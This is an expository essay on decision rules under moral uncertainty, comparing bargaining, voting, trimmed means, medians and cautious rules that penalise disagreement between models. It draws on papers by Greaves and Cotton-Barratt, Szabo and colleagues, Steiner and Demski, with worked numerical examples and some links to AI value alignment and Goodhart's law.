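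In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She enjoys the pie most and the curry least. She has a credence of 0.4 in a model on which only human welfare counts, 0.3 in one that adds the welfare of vertebrates, 0.1 in one that includes all animals, and 0.2 in a prohibition on eating pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

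This is doubtful if dinner is the only motion. The human-only model ranks the curry last, so its 40 delegates would lose by agreeing to it, whatever the lottery would otherwise have given them. The 30 delegates for vertebrates slightly prefer the linguine. To persuade these two groups, the other delegates would need to offer them something on another motion.

The proposal does not specify how broad each motion should be. If the parliament considers each choice separately, it can produce cycles like those of My Favourite Option, and delegates cannot trade a decision that matters little to them for one that matters a great deal. Considering all of a person's future choices together would solve both problems, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when the stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly clear. They also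 do not specify which deal the delegates would strike when several would benefit everyone.

### The Nash bargaining rule

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, does specify the deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and keep the negotiation, which they model with a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash. The agent first fixes a fallback point *d*, the outcome if the negotiators fail to agree. She considers only actions that are no worse than the fallback on any model. For each of these, she takes the gain over the fallback on each model, raises it to the power of her credence in that model, and multiplies the results:

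*N*(*a*) = Π (*t*(*a*) − *t*(*d*))^*c*(*t*).

She chooses the action with the largest product.

Suppose a decision-maker has 100 units of money to divide between two causes. She has credence 0.6 in a model where each unit spent on the first cause adds one point and spending on the second adds nothing, and credence 0.4 in a model where the reverse is true. If the models reach no agreement, she spends nothing and both models score 0.

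| Units to first cause | Units to second cause | Average score | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 52 | 51.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 56 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

If *x* is the amount for the first cause, the average is 0.6*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*) = 40 + 0.2*x*, which rises with *x*, so maximizing it gives all the money to the first cause. The Nash product is *x*^0.6 × (100 − *x*)^0.4. Its logarithm is 0.6 log *x* + 0.4 log(100 − *x*), which peaks where 0.6/*x* = 0.4/(100 − *x*), at *x* = 60. Maximizing the Nash product therefore divides the money in proportion to the credences.

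The rule does not need the models' scores to share a common unit. Multiplying the second model's scores by ten scales every product by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so their order does not change. Under averaging, the same change would shift everything to the second cause. Splitting a model into two identical copies that share its credence also makes no difference, because the copies' exponents sum to the original exponent.

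*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) restates the four conditions from which Nash derived the equal-weight version of his rule. The units used to measure each bargainer's utility must not affect the outcome. No available option may be better than the chosen one for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Bargainers in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that would not have been chosen must not change the outcome.

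When the agent has only two actions and the models disagree about them, the rule often recommends a lottery. In Steiner's example, only the tenth model prefers the strange meal to the ordinary one. If each model's fallback is the lower of its two ratings, the rule gives the strange meal a chance of 0.1, which is the credence in the tenth model. The chance would be the same if the tenth model preferred the strange meal by a single point, because with only two options, changing the size of the gap only changes the model's unit, which doesn't affect the result.

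### Choosing the fallback point

When people fail to reach a deal, their situation determines the fallback outcome. Models bargain only metaphorically, so their fallback has to be chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever one leads to sensible recommendations. It could be the lowest score available on each model, a lottery that picks each model's favourite action with probability equal to the credence in that model, or the result of doing nothing.

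The choice of fallback affects the split because a bargainer with a better fallback needs the agreement less and can hold out for more. In the division of 100 units, each cause receives its fallback amount plus a share of the remainder equal to its model's credence. If the second cause would receive 30 units without an agreement and the first would receive none, the other 70 divide into 42 and 28, and the final split is 42 to 58 instead of 60 to 40.

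An option that nobody would choose can also change the result by moving the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who must choose between grant applications and is unsure whether all sentient animals have moral status or only humans do. The final two columns below show the Nash rule applied to their scores, with equal credences and each model's lowest score as the fallback. The columns omit the exponents, which do not affect the order when credences are equal.

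| Application | All-species model | Humans-only model | Product without rat experiments | Product with rat experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 70 × 0 = 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 65 × 9 = 585 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | | 0 × 0 = 0 |

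The disease programme wins if the rat experiments are not an option. Adding them lowers the fallback on the all-species model from 10 to −50. On that model, the programme then gains 65 over the fallback and the cash transfers gain 60, so the programme's five-point lead is relatively small and the cash transfers win. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the fallback after leaving out any option that another beats on one model and at least matches on the rest, which excludes the rat experiments. They note that the same restriction would improve variance normalisation, which such options can also distort.

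The choice of fallback also affects an argument that Newberry and Ord make for the parliament. Suppose one action scores 10 on the first model and 1 on the second, another scores 1 and 10, and a third scores 5 on both. The third looks like a decent compromise between two barely acceptable options. No weighted average selects it, because one of the other actions always averages at least 5.5. But a parliament with 50 delegates for each model might not select it either. If all the delegates vote for their favourite action, the resulting lottery has an expected score of 5.5 on both models, so delegates who care about expected scores will reject the compromise. If the fallback is the lowest available score on each model, the compromise wins under the Nash rule, but only if the agent may not toss a coin between the other two actions.

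### A marketplace of models

Kaczmarek and colleagues derive their fallback from property rights. In their moral marketplace theory, an imaginary representative of each model owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that model. Representatives may spend their shares as they like, and they sign a contract only if it benefits everyone involved. If several contracts meet this condition, the Nash rule selects one.

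The argument for the marketplace starts with Jane, who intends to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming children abroad and one that favours local soup kitchens. On this view, she should divide the money in proportion to her credences, which is roughly how philanthropists already allocate billions of dollars. Averaging recommends such a split only by coincidence. In the marketplace, the split stands because neither theory's representative can do better than spending her own share.

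Plain proportional splitting fails in Jackson cases, named after Frank Jackson. In these cases the agent ought to take an option that she knows is not the best, because aiming for the best would be reckless. Susan's split vial is one example. In another, from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. The agent finds two views equally likely to be right: Peter Singer's, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe.

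| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If the bricks were divided equally between the shafts, debris would wash into both and kill all the animals. The reply is that the representatives would negotiate. For choices that the agent cannot divide, a lottery picks which representative decides, and each one's chance equals the credence in its model. Without a contract, Singer's representative can expect (10 + 20)/2 = 15 and Kagan's can expect (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. Both do better by agreeing to block neither shaft, which scores 16 for Singer's and 8 for Kagan's. Jackson cases therefore favour bargaining over a mechanical split.

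Bargaining also stops the representatives from undoing each other's work. Suppose Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, on which more happy people make the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. If each representative spends half the money, one on fertility treatment and the other on contraception, the effects cancel out. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares for fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. In the paper's example, the result scores 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on the first view and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on the second. The product of the two scores is 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is highest when all the money goes to nets. Averaging the scores also puts all the money into nets, but if the second view's scores are doubled, averaging puts it all into contraception.

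Sometimes the representatives have nothing to trade. For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.1 in a theory that tells him to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 0.9 in one that forbids it. The representatives cannot agree on anything, so the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing. One of the paper's three authors finds that plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper also offers a version in which the agent takes whichever action the lottery makes most likely, so he does not push. But in any choice between two actions on which two models disagree, this version follows the model with more credence and ignores the stakes. It therefore falls into the trap Gustafsson described, unless the agent can bargain over a whole plan before new evidence arrives.

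### Small worlds and coin tosses

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash rule can select different actions depending on whether an agent makes her choices separately or together. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also donate $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, under which the donation matters far more than the killing, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters far more. The scores below list utilitarianism first and common-sense morality second.

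| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the rule is applied to each choice separately, the models conflict directly and there is no room for a deal, so Jenny should toss a coin for each choice. The two tosses make the four combinations equally likely, for an expected score of 0 on both models. Applying the rule to both choices together allows a trade, with each model deciding the issue that has higher stakes under that model. Under the rule, Jenny should then let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both models. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any boundary short of all the choices in a lifetime seems arbitrary. Averaging on fixed scales avoids this problem as long as the two issues are separable in every model.

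Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both matters at once, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. This is less arbitrary than drawing the boundary wherever it gives a pleasing answer, but it means two agents with the same models, credences and opportunities may get different advice because one can plan further ahead.

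Another objection is that the rule is indifferent between splitting the money and holding a lottery for all of it. In the example with 100 units, a 60 to 40 split has the same expected scores as a lottery with those odds that gives everything to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with a lottery. In the marketplace version, the split is at least the default, and the representatives have no reason to replace it with a lottery that benefits neither of them.

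In a 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging. The published version (2024) leaves open which is better. That version of averaging sets its exchange rates from the structure of each model's scores, as variance normalisation does, and they find that it shares many of the advantages people had hoped to get from a parliament.

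### Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley experiments

In 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman turned some of these rules into working programs, which they described as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agents moved around a small grid while a trolley headed towards *X* people. One value model, utilitarianism, subtracted a point for each person harmed. The other was deontological, meaning that it judged actions by rules, and subtracted points only for harm the agent caused.

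In the simplest task, the agent could divert the trolley towards a single bystander. Averaging was sensitive to the choice of units. If there are five people on the track and diverting scores −1 on the deontological model, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 0.2. Rescaling the same model so that diverting scores −10 raises the threshold to about 0.71.

Nash voting, one of the alternatives tested, treats each model as a separate learner with the same budget of votes for the whole task. At each step, each learner draws on its budget to vote for or against the available actions, and the action with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could do better by changing only its own votes. Despite the similar name, the method has little in common with Nash bargaining.

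In the simple task, the model with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. There was only one decision to make, so neither learner had any reason to save votes. Votes became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row. In another task, the agent could push a large man onto the track (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−*X* and 0). Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, even when the credences were nearly equal, because the stronger learner could counter its opponent's votes exactly. Training against unpredictable opponents produced an occasional compromise.

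The other alternative was variance voting, adapted to a series of decisions. A model's vote for an action is how far the action's expected future score exceeds the average for the available actions, divided by the typical spread of that model's scores across the situations the agent meets. Variance voting responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when credences were close.

Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday action that scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Although this action scored badly on both models, in many cases its presence changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, whereas Nash voting was unaffected. In a simplified calculation with five people on the track and each model's spread taken from only the available actions, utilitarianism needs a credence above 0.5 to get the trolley diverted when doomsday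 is absent. Adding doomsday raises this threshold to about 0.89, because it widens the utilitarian spread so much that dividing by it almost erases the difference between the other actions' scores. Deleting actions that score badly on every model would solve this case, but the problem would return if doomsday scored well on a third model, even one with a tiny credence.

Another task exposed a fault that appears only when decisions come in sequence. The agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Q-learning, a common learning method, estimates each model's future score as if that model would control every later step. The utilitarian model therefore voted strongly for the lie but then lost the vote on pushing, so the lie served no purpose. Estimating the scores that would follow from the agent's actual joint decisions largely removed the error.

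These were tiny environments with hand-written scores, and the paper does not claim that either voting rule is best. Later work has moved towards whose values an AI system should follow. *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining* (Lloyd, 2024) starts from the danger that a system will pursue objectives that reflect only some people's values. Hughes and Nguyen propose a procedure in which a system detects a conflict of values, determines whether it is a real disagreement or the product of a poor proxy, applies a stated policy, and discloses the trade-off so that others can audit it. If the models stand for groups of people, the choice of fallback point in a bargain becomes a question of fairness, because a group that does well without an agreement can demand more for its consent.

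## Trimmed means and medians against a single extreme model

Unlike voting and bargaining, which replace the average, trimming removes the most extreme scores and then averages the rest. This is meant to prevent fanaticism, where a low-credence model controls the choice because its scores are very large. Makins notes in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that some philosophers reserve the word "fanaticism" for infinite scores and call the finite problem "swamping".

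Szabo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway. The robot has time for only one of two rooms. Through an open door on the right, it can see a collapsed person in a room that will burn out before the firefighters arrive. The door on the left is closed, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that the four people who live behind it are still inside.

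A utilitarian model compares two expected lives with one and favours the left room, scoring it −1 and the right room −2. A deontological model holds that the robot must save a person it finds in immediate danger, and scores the left room −10,000 and the right −1,000. Nearly all the people the robot serves are utilitarians, so it has a credence of 0.99 in the first model and 0.01 in the second. The averages are

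left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99,

right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98.

The robot enters the right room. The two rooms are 9,000 points apart on the deontological model and one point apart on the utilitarian model, so the deontological model would determine the choice at any credence above about 0.011%. Giving both models the same range would prevent this, but Szabo and colleagues assume that the scores are already on a common scale, so rescaling them would misstate how much is at stake on the deontological model.

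A single extreme model distorts the average even more if its scores can be infinite. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten people by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is 9.99 points better than not lying, and 1% in an absolutist view on which no consequences can justify a lie. If the lie scores minus infinity on that view, its average is also minus infinity, however small his credence in the view. He should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten die is absolutely wrong. Both options then average minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them.

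The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that Doug could give such views zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is overconfident, since Doug would have reason to take absolutism seriously if all his intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection. They propose instead that he be unsure how to calibrate the two views. If a lie is set as equally bad on both views, rather than saving a life as equally good, then saving a life matters infinitely more under utilitarianism than under absolutism, and the lie no longer counts as infinitely bad. Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. But if his credence in absolutism is 1%, that threshold is about 0.01%, so an even smaller credence now determines his choice.

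### How to trim an average

An average is sensitive to outliers because any change in a model's score, however large, moves the average by that change multiplied by the model's credence. If the deontological model scored the left room −1,000,000 instead of −10,000, the room's average would fall by a further 9,900. A median depends only on the order of the scores, so the lowest score can fall further without affecting it.

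To calculate Szabo and colleagues' trimmed mean, the agent first chooses a share *k* between 0 and 0.5. For each action, she sorts the models by their scores. Starting from the lowest score, she removes models as long as the total credence removed does not exceed *k*. She does the same from the highest score down, then averages the remaining scores.

With *k* = 0.1, the robot removes the deontological model from the bottom of the list for the left room, because the model's credence of 0.01 is less than 0.1. It cannot remove the utilitarian model, which has a credence of 0.99. The same happens for the right room, so only the utilitarian scores remain and the robot enters the left room.

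The weighted median is the score with at most half of the credence below it and at most half above it. If two scores qualify, Szabo and colleagues take their midpoint, which assumes that the distance between them is meaningful. The table also includes maximin, which ranks each action by its lowest score on any model.

| Rule | Left room | Right room | Robot enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −100.99 | −11.98 | Right |
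| Maximin | −10,000 | −1,000 | Right |
| Trimmed mean, *k* = 0.1 | −1 | −2 | Left |
| Weighted median | −1 | −2 | Left |

After trimming, the agent should rescale the remaining credences to sum to 1. The trimmed mean as Szabo and colleagues define it leaves them at their original values, so the robot's scores should strictly be −0.99 and −1.98. This makes no difference here, but it can matter when the agent removes more credence for one action than for another. If the agent removes 0.1 of credence for an action that scores 10 on every remaining model, that action gets only 9 and loses to one that averages 9.5 with no credence removed.

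The other problem comes from removing only whole models. With *k* = 0.1, an extreme model with a credence of 0.10 loses all its weight, while one with 0.11 keeps all of it. If the agent divided the second model into two near-identical versions with 0.055 each, she could remove one and halve the weight. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, discuss a similar rule for gambles and recommend cutting only part of an outcome on the boundary. Applied to models, this means removing exactly *k* of the credence from each end. The extreme model then keeps 0.01 of its 0.11, however many versions the agent divides it into.

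### Four results about fanaticism

Szabo and colleagues present what they call the first formal definition of fanaticism. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, for any set of models and any menu, one can add new models with a total credence of at most *k* that determine the result. The combined ranking must match the one that the new models would give alone and differ from the one that the original models would give alone. A rule is Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if it is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between 0 and 0.5.

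The word "always" excludes ordinary tie-breaking. If two models with equal credence rank the rooms in opposite orders by the same margin, a third with a credence of 0.01 can decide the outcome, but only because the other two cancel out. Szabo and colleagues consider that reasonable.

Averaging is Pascalian, meaning that a model with very low credence can determine the ranking of actions if its scores are extreme enough. Suppose every action's average on the original models lies between −*s* and *s*, so no two differ by more than 2*s*. Add a model with credence *c* that ranks the actions in any order, and give the action in place *i* from the bottom a score of *i* × (2*s* + 1)/*c*. Weighting by *c* cancels the division, so each step up the new model's ranking adds 2*s* + 1 points to the average, more than the original models can offset. If *s* is 10 and *c* is 0.001, steps of 21,000 in the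 new model's scores are enough.

Maximin is also Pascalian, because credences do not affect it. If a new model scores every action below the lowest score from any original model, its scores are always the minimum, so the combined ranking is the same as the new model's. Very high scores have no such effect. If the deontological model scored the rooms 1,000 and 2,000, maximin would use the utilitarian scores and send the robot left.

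The trimmed mean is fanatical only for models with a total credence above *k*. A model with a credence above *k* is never trimmed entirely, so large enough scores from it determine the ranking, as they do with averaging. If a single original model prefers one action to another, adding models with a total credence of at most *k* leaves the original with more than half of the credence. The added models are all trimmed, at one end or the other, so the original ranking stands.

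The median is not fanatical at any level below 0.5. The same example proves this, because a model with more than half the credence always supplies the median.

These last two proofs are weaker than they may seem. A fanatical rule must be vulnerable whatever the original models are, so a single resistant example is enough to show that a rule is not fanatical. Models with little credence can still decide some choices. Suppose two models have a credence of 0.495 each. The first scores action A at 1,000 and B at 0, and the second scores A at 0 and B at 1. A third model, with the remaining 0.01, scores A at −5 and B at 5. The medians are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the agent chooses B. Without the third model, the medians would have been 500 for A and 0.5 for B, and she would have chosen A. The median does limit the influence of such models, because models with less than half of the credence in total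 cannot move an action's median outside the range of the other models' scores.

### What the agent loses

People wear seatbelts because a crash, though unlikely, would be very bad. Makins uses this example to show why sensitivity to stakes is attractive, and argues that the same sensitivity produces swamping. A rule that limits swamping must therefore give up some of it.

The median discards most of the information about stakes. Makins describes a lottery winner who has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view and 0.6 in a view that favours relatives. The impartial view scores giving to a malaria charity at 1,000 and giving to her family at 10, while the other view scores them at 40 and 60. The averages are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, but the medians are 40 and 60, so under the median the money goes to her family. She gains 20 points on one view and loses 990 on another that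 is two-thirds as likely. Whenever one model has more than half of the credence, the median equals that model's score, whatever is at stake on the others.

The median therefore shares the faults of My Favourite Theory. Under the median, Susan should give the whole vial to Anne if her credence in the human-only model is 0.51, but to Charlotte if it is 0.49. Splitting the vial is the median choice only when her credences are exactly equal. The median is also vulnerable to Gustafsson's trap, since it follows whichever model the new paper supports.

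A trimmed mean with a small *k* avoids these results because each of the competing models has more credence than the cut removes. But it also discards unlikely but justified warnings. In a variant of Steiner's example, nine models rate the strange meal 8, and the tenth, the only one that considers a possible allergy, rates it −1,000. All ten still rate the ordinary meal 7. The strange meal's mean rating is −92.8, but trimming by 0.1 removes the −1,000 and raises the mean to 8, so the agent chooses the strange meal and risks an allergic reaction to gain one point.

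### Reckless or timid

Beckstead and Thomas argue that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, your chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

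A theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. A timid theory at some point allows you to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability. Under a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Averages, trimmed means and medians all rank options by a single number, so they can't be non-transitive.

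If we apply these methods to the tickets, using probabilities in place of credences, an agent who averages the years accepts every trade. An agent who uses the median accepts 692 trades and refuses the next, which would bring the probability of success just below one half. With a trimmed mean and *k* = 0.1, she accepts 2,301 and refuses the next. By then she has about a 90% chance of dying that night, but she will not accept another 0.01 percentage points of risk for ten times as many years.

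Another of their examples is harder for a defender of trimming to accept. Suppose a scheme has a probability of 0.1 of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000 with probability 0.099 and 999 with probability 0.001. The improved version seems clearly better, but a trimmed mean with *k* = 0.0995 ranks it lower. Trimming removes the whole chance of saving 10,000, so the ranking depends only on the difference between saving 1,000 lives and saving 999.

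Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Given some modest further assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is nearly certain no infinite payoff is possible. If it were reckless, it would probably still spend almost everything on looking for one instead of building a utopia.

An agent also cannot avoid recklessness just by having most of her credence in timid models. Suppose that she and each of her models rank gambles by expected utility, and that she respects a strong form of the unanimity condition. She must prefer one action to another whenever every model rates it at least as high and at least one rates it higher, and she must be indifferent between them whenever every model rates them equally. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted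 sum of the models' utility functions, with positive weights. If one model's utilities have no upper limit, neither does the sum, so any credence in a reckless model makes her reckless. This argument needs no prior method for comparing utilities between models. Trimming avoids this result only because a trimmed mean does not follow expected utility theory and can violate the unanimity condition.

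### Choosing *k*

Setting *k* to 0 gives the ordinary average, and as *k* approaches 0.5 the trimmed mean approaches the median. Szabo and colleagues suggest a moderate value but do not specify one. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any cut-off can exclude all the objectionable long shots and nothing else. If an agent ignores probabilities up to 0.00001, she will still accept a gamble at 0.000011 when the prize is large enough, though that gamble is hardly more sensible than one at 0.00001. They mention that a vague threshold might reduce this problem.

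Knowing what the credences represent can narrow the choice of *k*. If the models are estimates of one person's tastes, *k* should at least equal the share of models likely to be badly wrong about unfamiliar options. A *k* slightly below that share provides little protection. In Steiner's original example, where one model in ten rates the strange meal 1,000 and the rest rate it 2, removing exactly 0.1 from each end gives a trimmed mean of 2. Removing 0.09 gives about 14, which is still higher than the ordinary meal's 7. If the credences are shares of a population, there is no error rate to estimate. A *k* of 0.1 then means that the agent may disregard how strongly a tenth of the public objects to an action, even if they are the people it would harm.

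The same *k* also applies at both ends of the scale. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism to include sacrifices to reduce a tiny chance of disaster as well as sacrifices to increase a tiny chance of an enormous good. Symmetric trimming rules out both. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about disasters even less plausible than timidity about benefits. Near the cut-off, an agent who ignores the worst outcomes would accept vastly more suffering in exchange for a tiny reduction in its probability.

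Someone who agrees might cut only the highest scores. That would keep the allergy warning, but it would also keep the deontological model's −10,000, and the robot would again choose the right room. Whether a score looks like a warning or an attraction also depends on the zero point. Adding 10,000 to both of the deontological model's scores makes them 0 for the left room and 9,000 for the right. The averages keep their order, but the model's strong warning against the left room now looks like a strong attraction to the right one, and cutting the highest scores removes it. An agent can treat warnings differently only if the models' scores are comparable in level as well as in the size of their differences. Rules that give low scores more weight than high ones, such as maximin, have the same requirement.

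## Disagreement between models as a reason for caution

A trimmed mean removes extreme scores whatever the reason for them. Steiner proposes using disagreement between models as a warning. He thinks that models of a person's preferences have a domain of validity, a range of situations in which they are reliable, just as Newtonian mechanics works for cars and planets but fails at a large fraction of the speed of light. A designer could set each model's limits in advance, but Steiner finds it more useful to compare many reasonable models. The agent can trust the models where they roughly agree and should trust them less as their scores spread apart.

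The models have to agree about your preferences, not just your behaviour. Two models might always predict the same behaviour from you and still disagree completely about what you would want in certain situations. Those situations are outside the domain of validity, however good the predictions are. In the ten-model meal example, the ordinary meal is inside the domain because every model rates it 7. The strange meal is outside because the models give it ratings of 2 and 1,000.

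Steiner's view in *Goodhart: Endgame* is that no indescribable paradise is waiting where the models diverge, and that the idea of the person having preferences breaks down there.

### How a search finds the errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once somebody optimises for it. One cause is that searching for the highest score also selects for errors that raise it.

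Suppose each of ten models has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overrating any given dish by 1,000 points, independently of the others. On a menu of ten dishes, there is about a 10% chance that at least one model overrates at least one dish. On a menu of 1,000 dishes, the chance is over 99.99%. A single error adds 100 points to a dish's average, far more than any real difference between dishes on a ten-point scale. An agent that picks the dish with the highest average will therefore almost always order an overrated dish from the longer menu. Underrating a dish does less damage, because the agent only skips a dish it might have liked.

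### Rules that penalise spread

Four rules make an agent more cautious when its models disagree. It can take the mean of the scores the models give an action and subtract a multiple of their standard deviation. It can use only the lowest score (maximin). It can average the worst fraction of the scores, such as the lowest fifth, which investors call conditional value at risk. Or it can use a soft maximin, which transforms each score before averaging so that low scores count for more.

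Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas compare several such transformations in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They prefer one that replaces a score *x* with ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is above zero and with 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise. Each further gain then adds less than the one before, and each further loss subtracts more.

The table applies the rules to the original strange meal, to the variant in which nine models rate it 8 and the tenth rates it −1,000 because of an allergy, and to the ordinary meal.

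| Rule | Strange meal | Strange meal with allergy warning | Ordinary meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | −92.8 | 7 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | −395.2 | 7 |
| Lowest score | 2 | −1,000 | 7 |
| Average of the lowest fifth | 2 | −496 | 7 |
| Soft maximin | 1.68 | about −2 × 10^433 | 2.08 |

All four cautious rules select the ordinary meal in both cases. The tenth model's high rating sways the mean but not these rules, and they still count its allergy warning, which trimming by 0.1 discards.

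The standard deviation rule also penalises unusually high scores, which is a serious fault. Suppose nine models rate a new dish 8 and the tenth rates it 1,000. Every model prefers it to the ordinary meal, but its mean minus one standard deviation is 107.2 − 297.6 = −190.4, so the agent refuses it, violating the unanimity condition. This cannot happen under the other three rules, because raising a model's score never lowers the result. Using a smaller multiple of the standard deviation makes the mistake rarer, but with any multiple below about 0.32, the agent would choose the original strange meal.

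Soft maximin makes fanaticism harder but still possible. The strange meal would win if the tenth model rated it above about 54,550. Smith and colleagues also consider using 1 − e^(−*x*) for all scores. The transformed score never exceeds 1, so no rating from the tenth model could make the strange meal win. They designed these functions for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, and the absurd figure for the allergy warning comes from applying one of them far outside that range.

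### One true model or several acceptable ones

Steiner favours caution because he thinks several models of a person can be acceptable at once. If only one were correct and the agent did not know which, he says, it should instead update its credences by Bayes's rule and average the scores. When several models are acceptable, caution is a preference about how to be modelled: he does not want an agent to pursue an outcome because one model rates it as ecstasy while other reasonable models cannot interpret it. On this view, the agent has to learn how much caution each person wants. An adventurous diner, for example, might prefer an agent that follows whichever model rates an option highest.

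A single true model would rule out extra caution only if we assume expected utility theory. A risk-averse agent could believe that exactly one model is true and still give extra weight to the possibility that this model scores the action low. MacAskill and Ord allow for this. Defenders of averaging can answer that if the scores already measure how much each outcome matters, an additional penalty counts the same badness twice. But that dispute is about how to treat risk and does not depend on how many models are true.

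Averaging also requires credences the agent can trust. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski questions whether an agent can have them. He is replying to Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent can avoid Goodhart's law by properly representing its uncertainty about values. Demski accepts that averaging is the best strategy if the true scoring function comes from the agent's probability distribution and the distribution accounts for everything that counts as evidence. No real agent meets that condition, because the world is much more complicated than any distribution the agent can write down. If optimising a slightly wrong scoring function is dangerous, so is optimising a weighted average of such functions, because the average is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to expect it to withstand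 an unlimited amount.

Even including the true model in the set guarantees little. The agent's credences determine the rate at which it trades one model's points for another's, but they don't reserve a share of the world for each model. An agent evenly divided between a model that scores outcomes by paperclips and one that scores them by staples has no reason to make some of each. If staples need less metal, it may make only staples. Demski concludes that the true model needs a credence above one half to guarantee it any influence in the worst case, though he notes that plausible models usually overlap, which makes the worst case less likely. Armstrong replies that the true model would also be better protected if its score fell steeply whenever something essential was missing, since the average would then fall steeply too. He agrees that the set must include the true model, and proposes to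 define human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so that the set would include it by definition.

Some of what looks like caution may just be better estimation. Demski asks for calibrated estimates, meaning that nobody could predictably improve them by adjusting them up or down according to their size. Suppose that, in past experience, a rating as extreme as 1,000 or −1,000 has been right only 4% of the time, and the other nine models have been right otherwise. The tenth model's expected rating for the strange meal is then 0.04 × 1,000 + 0.96 × 2 = 41.9, and the meal's mean falls from 101.8 to about 6.0. The same correction raises the mean of the allergy variant from −92.8 to only about 4.0. The agent orders the ordinary meal both times without any penalty for spread. But Demski notes that calibration depends on experience, and an agent has little experience of extreme scores.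 A penalty for spread can compensate for that lack of experience even if only one model is true.

### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) described an early experiment that combined uncertainty about a single true reward function with planning for the worst case. Their agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wanted. They assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The probability that the designer writes a particular function is proportional to exp(*βV*), where *V* is the true value of the resulting behaviour in that environment and *β* measures her competence. The agent inverts this formula to infer which true reward functions are likely.

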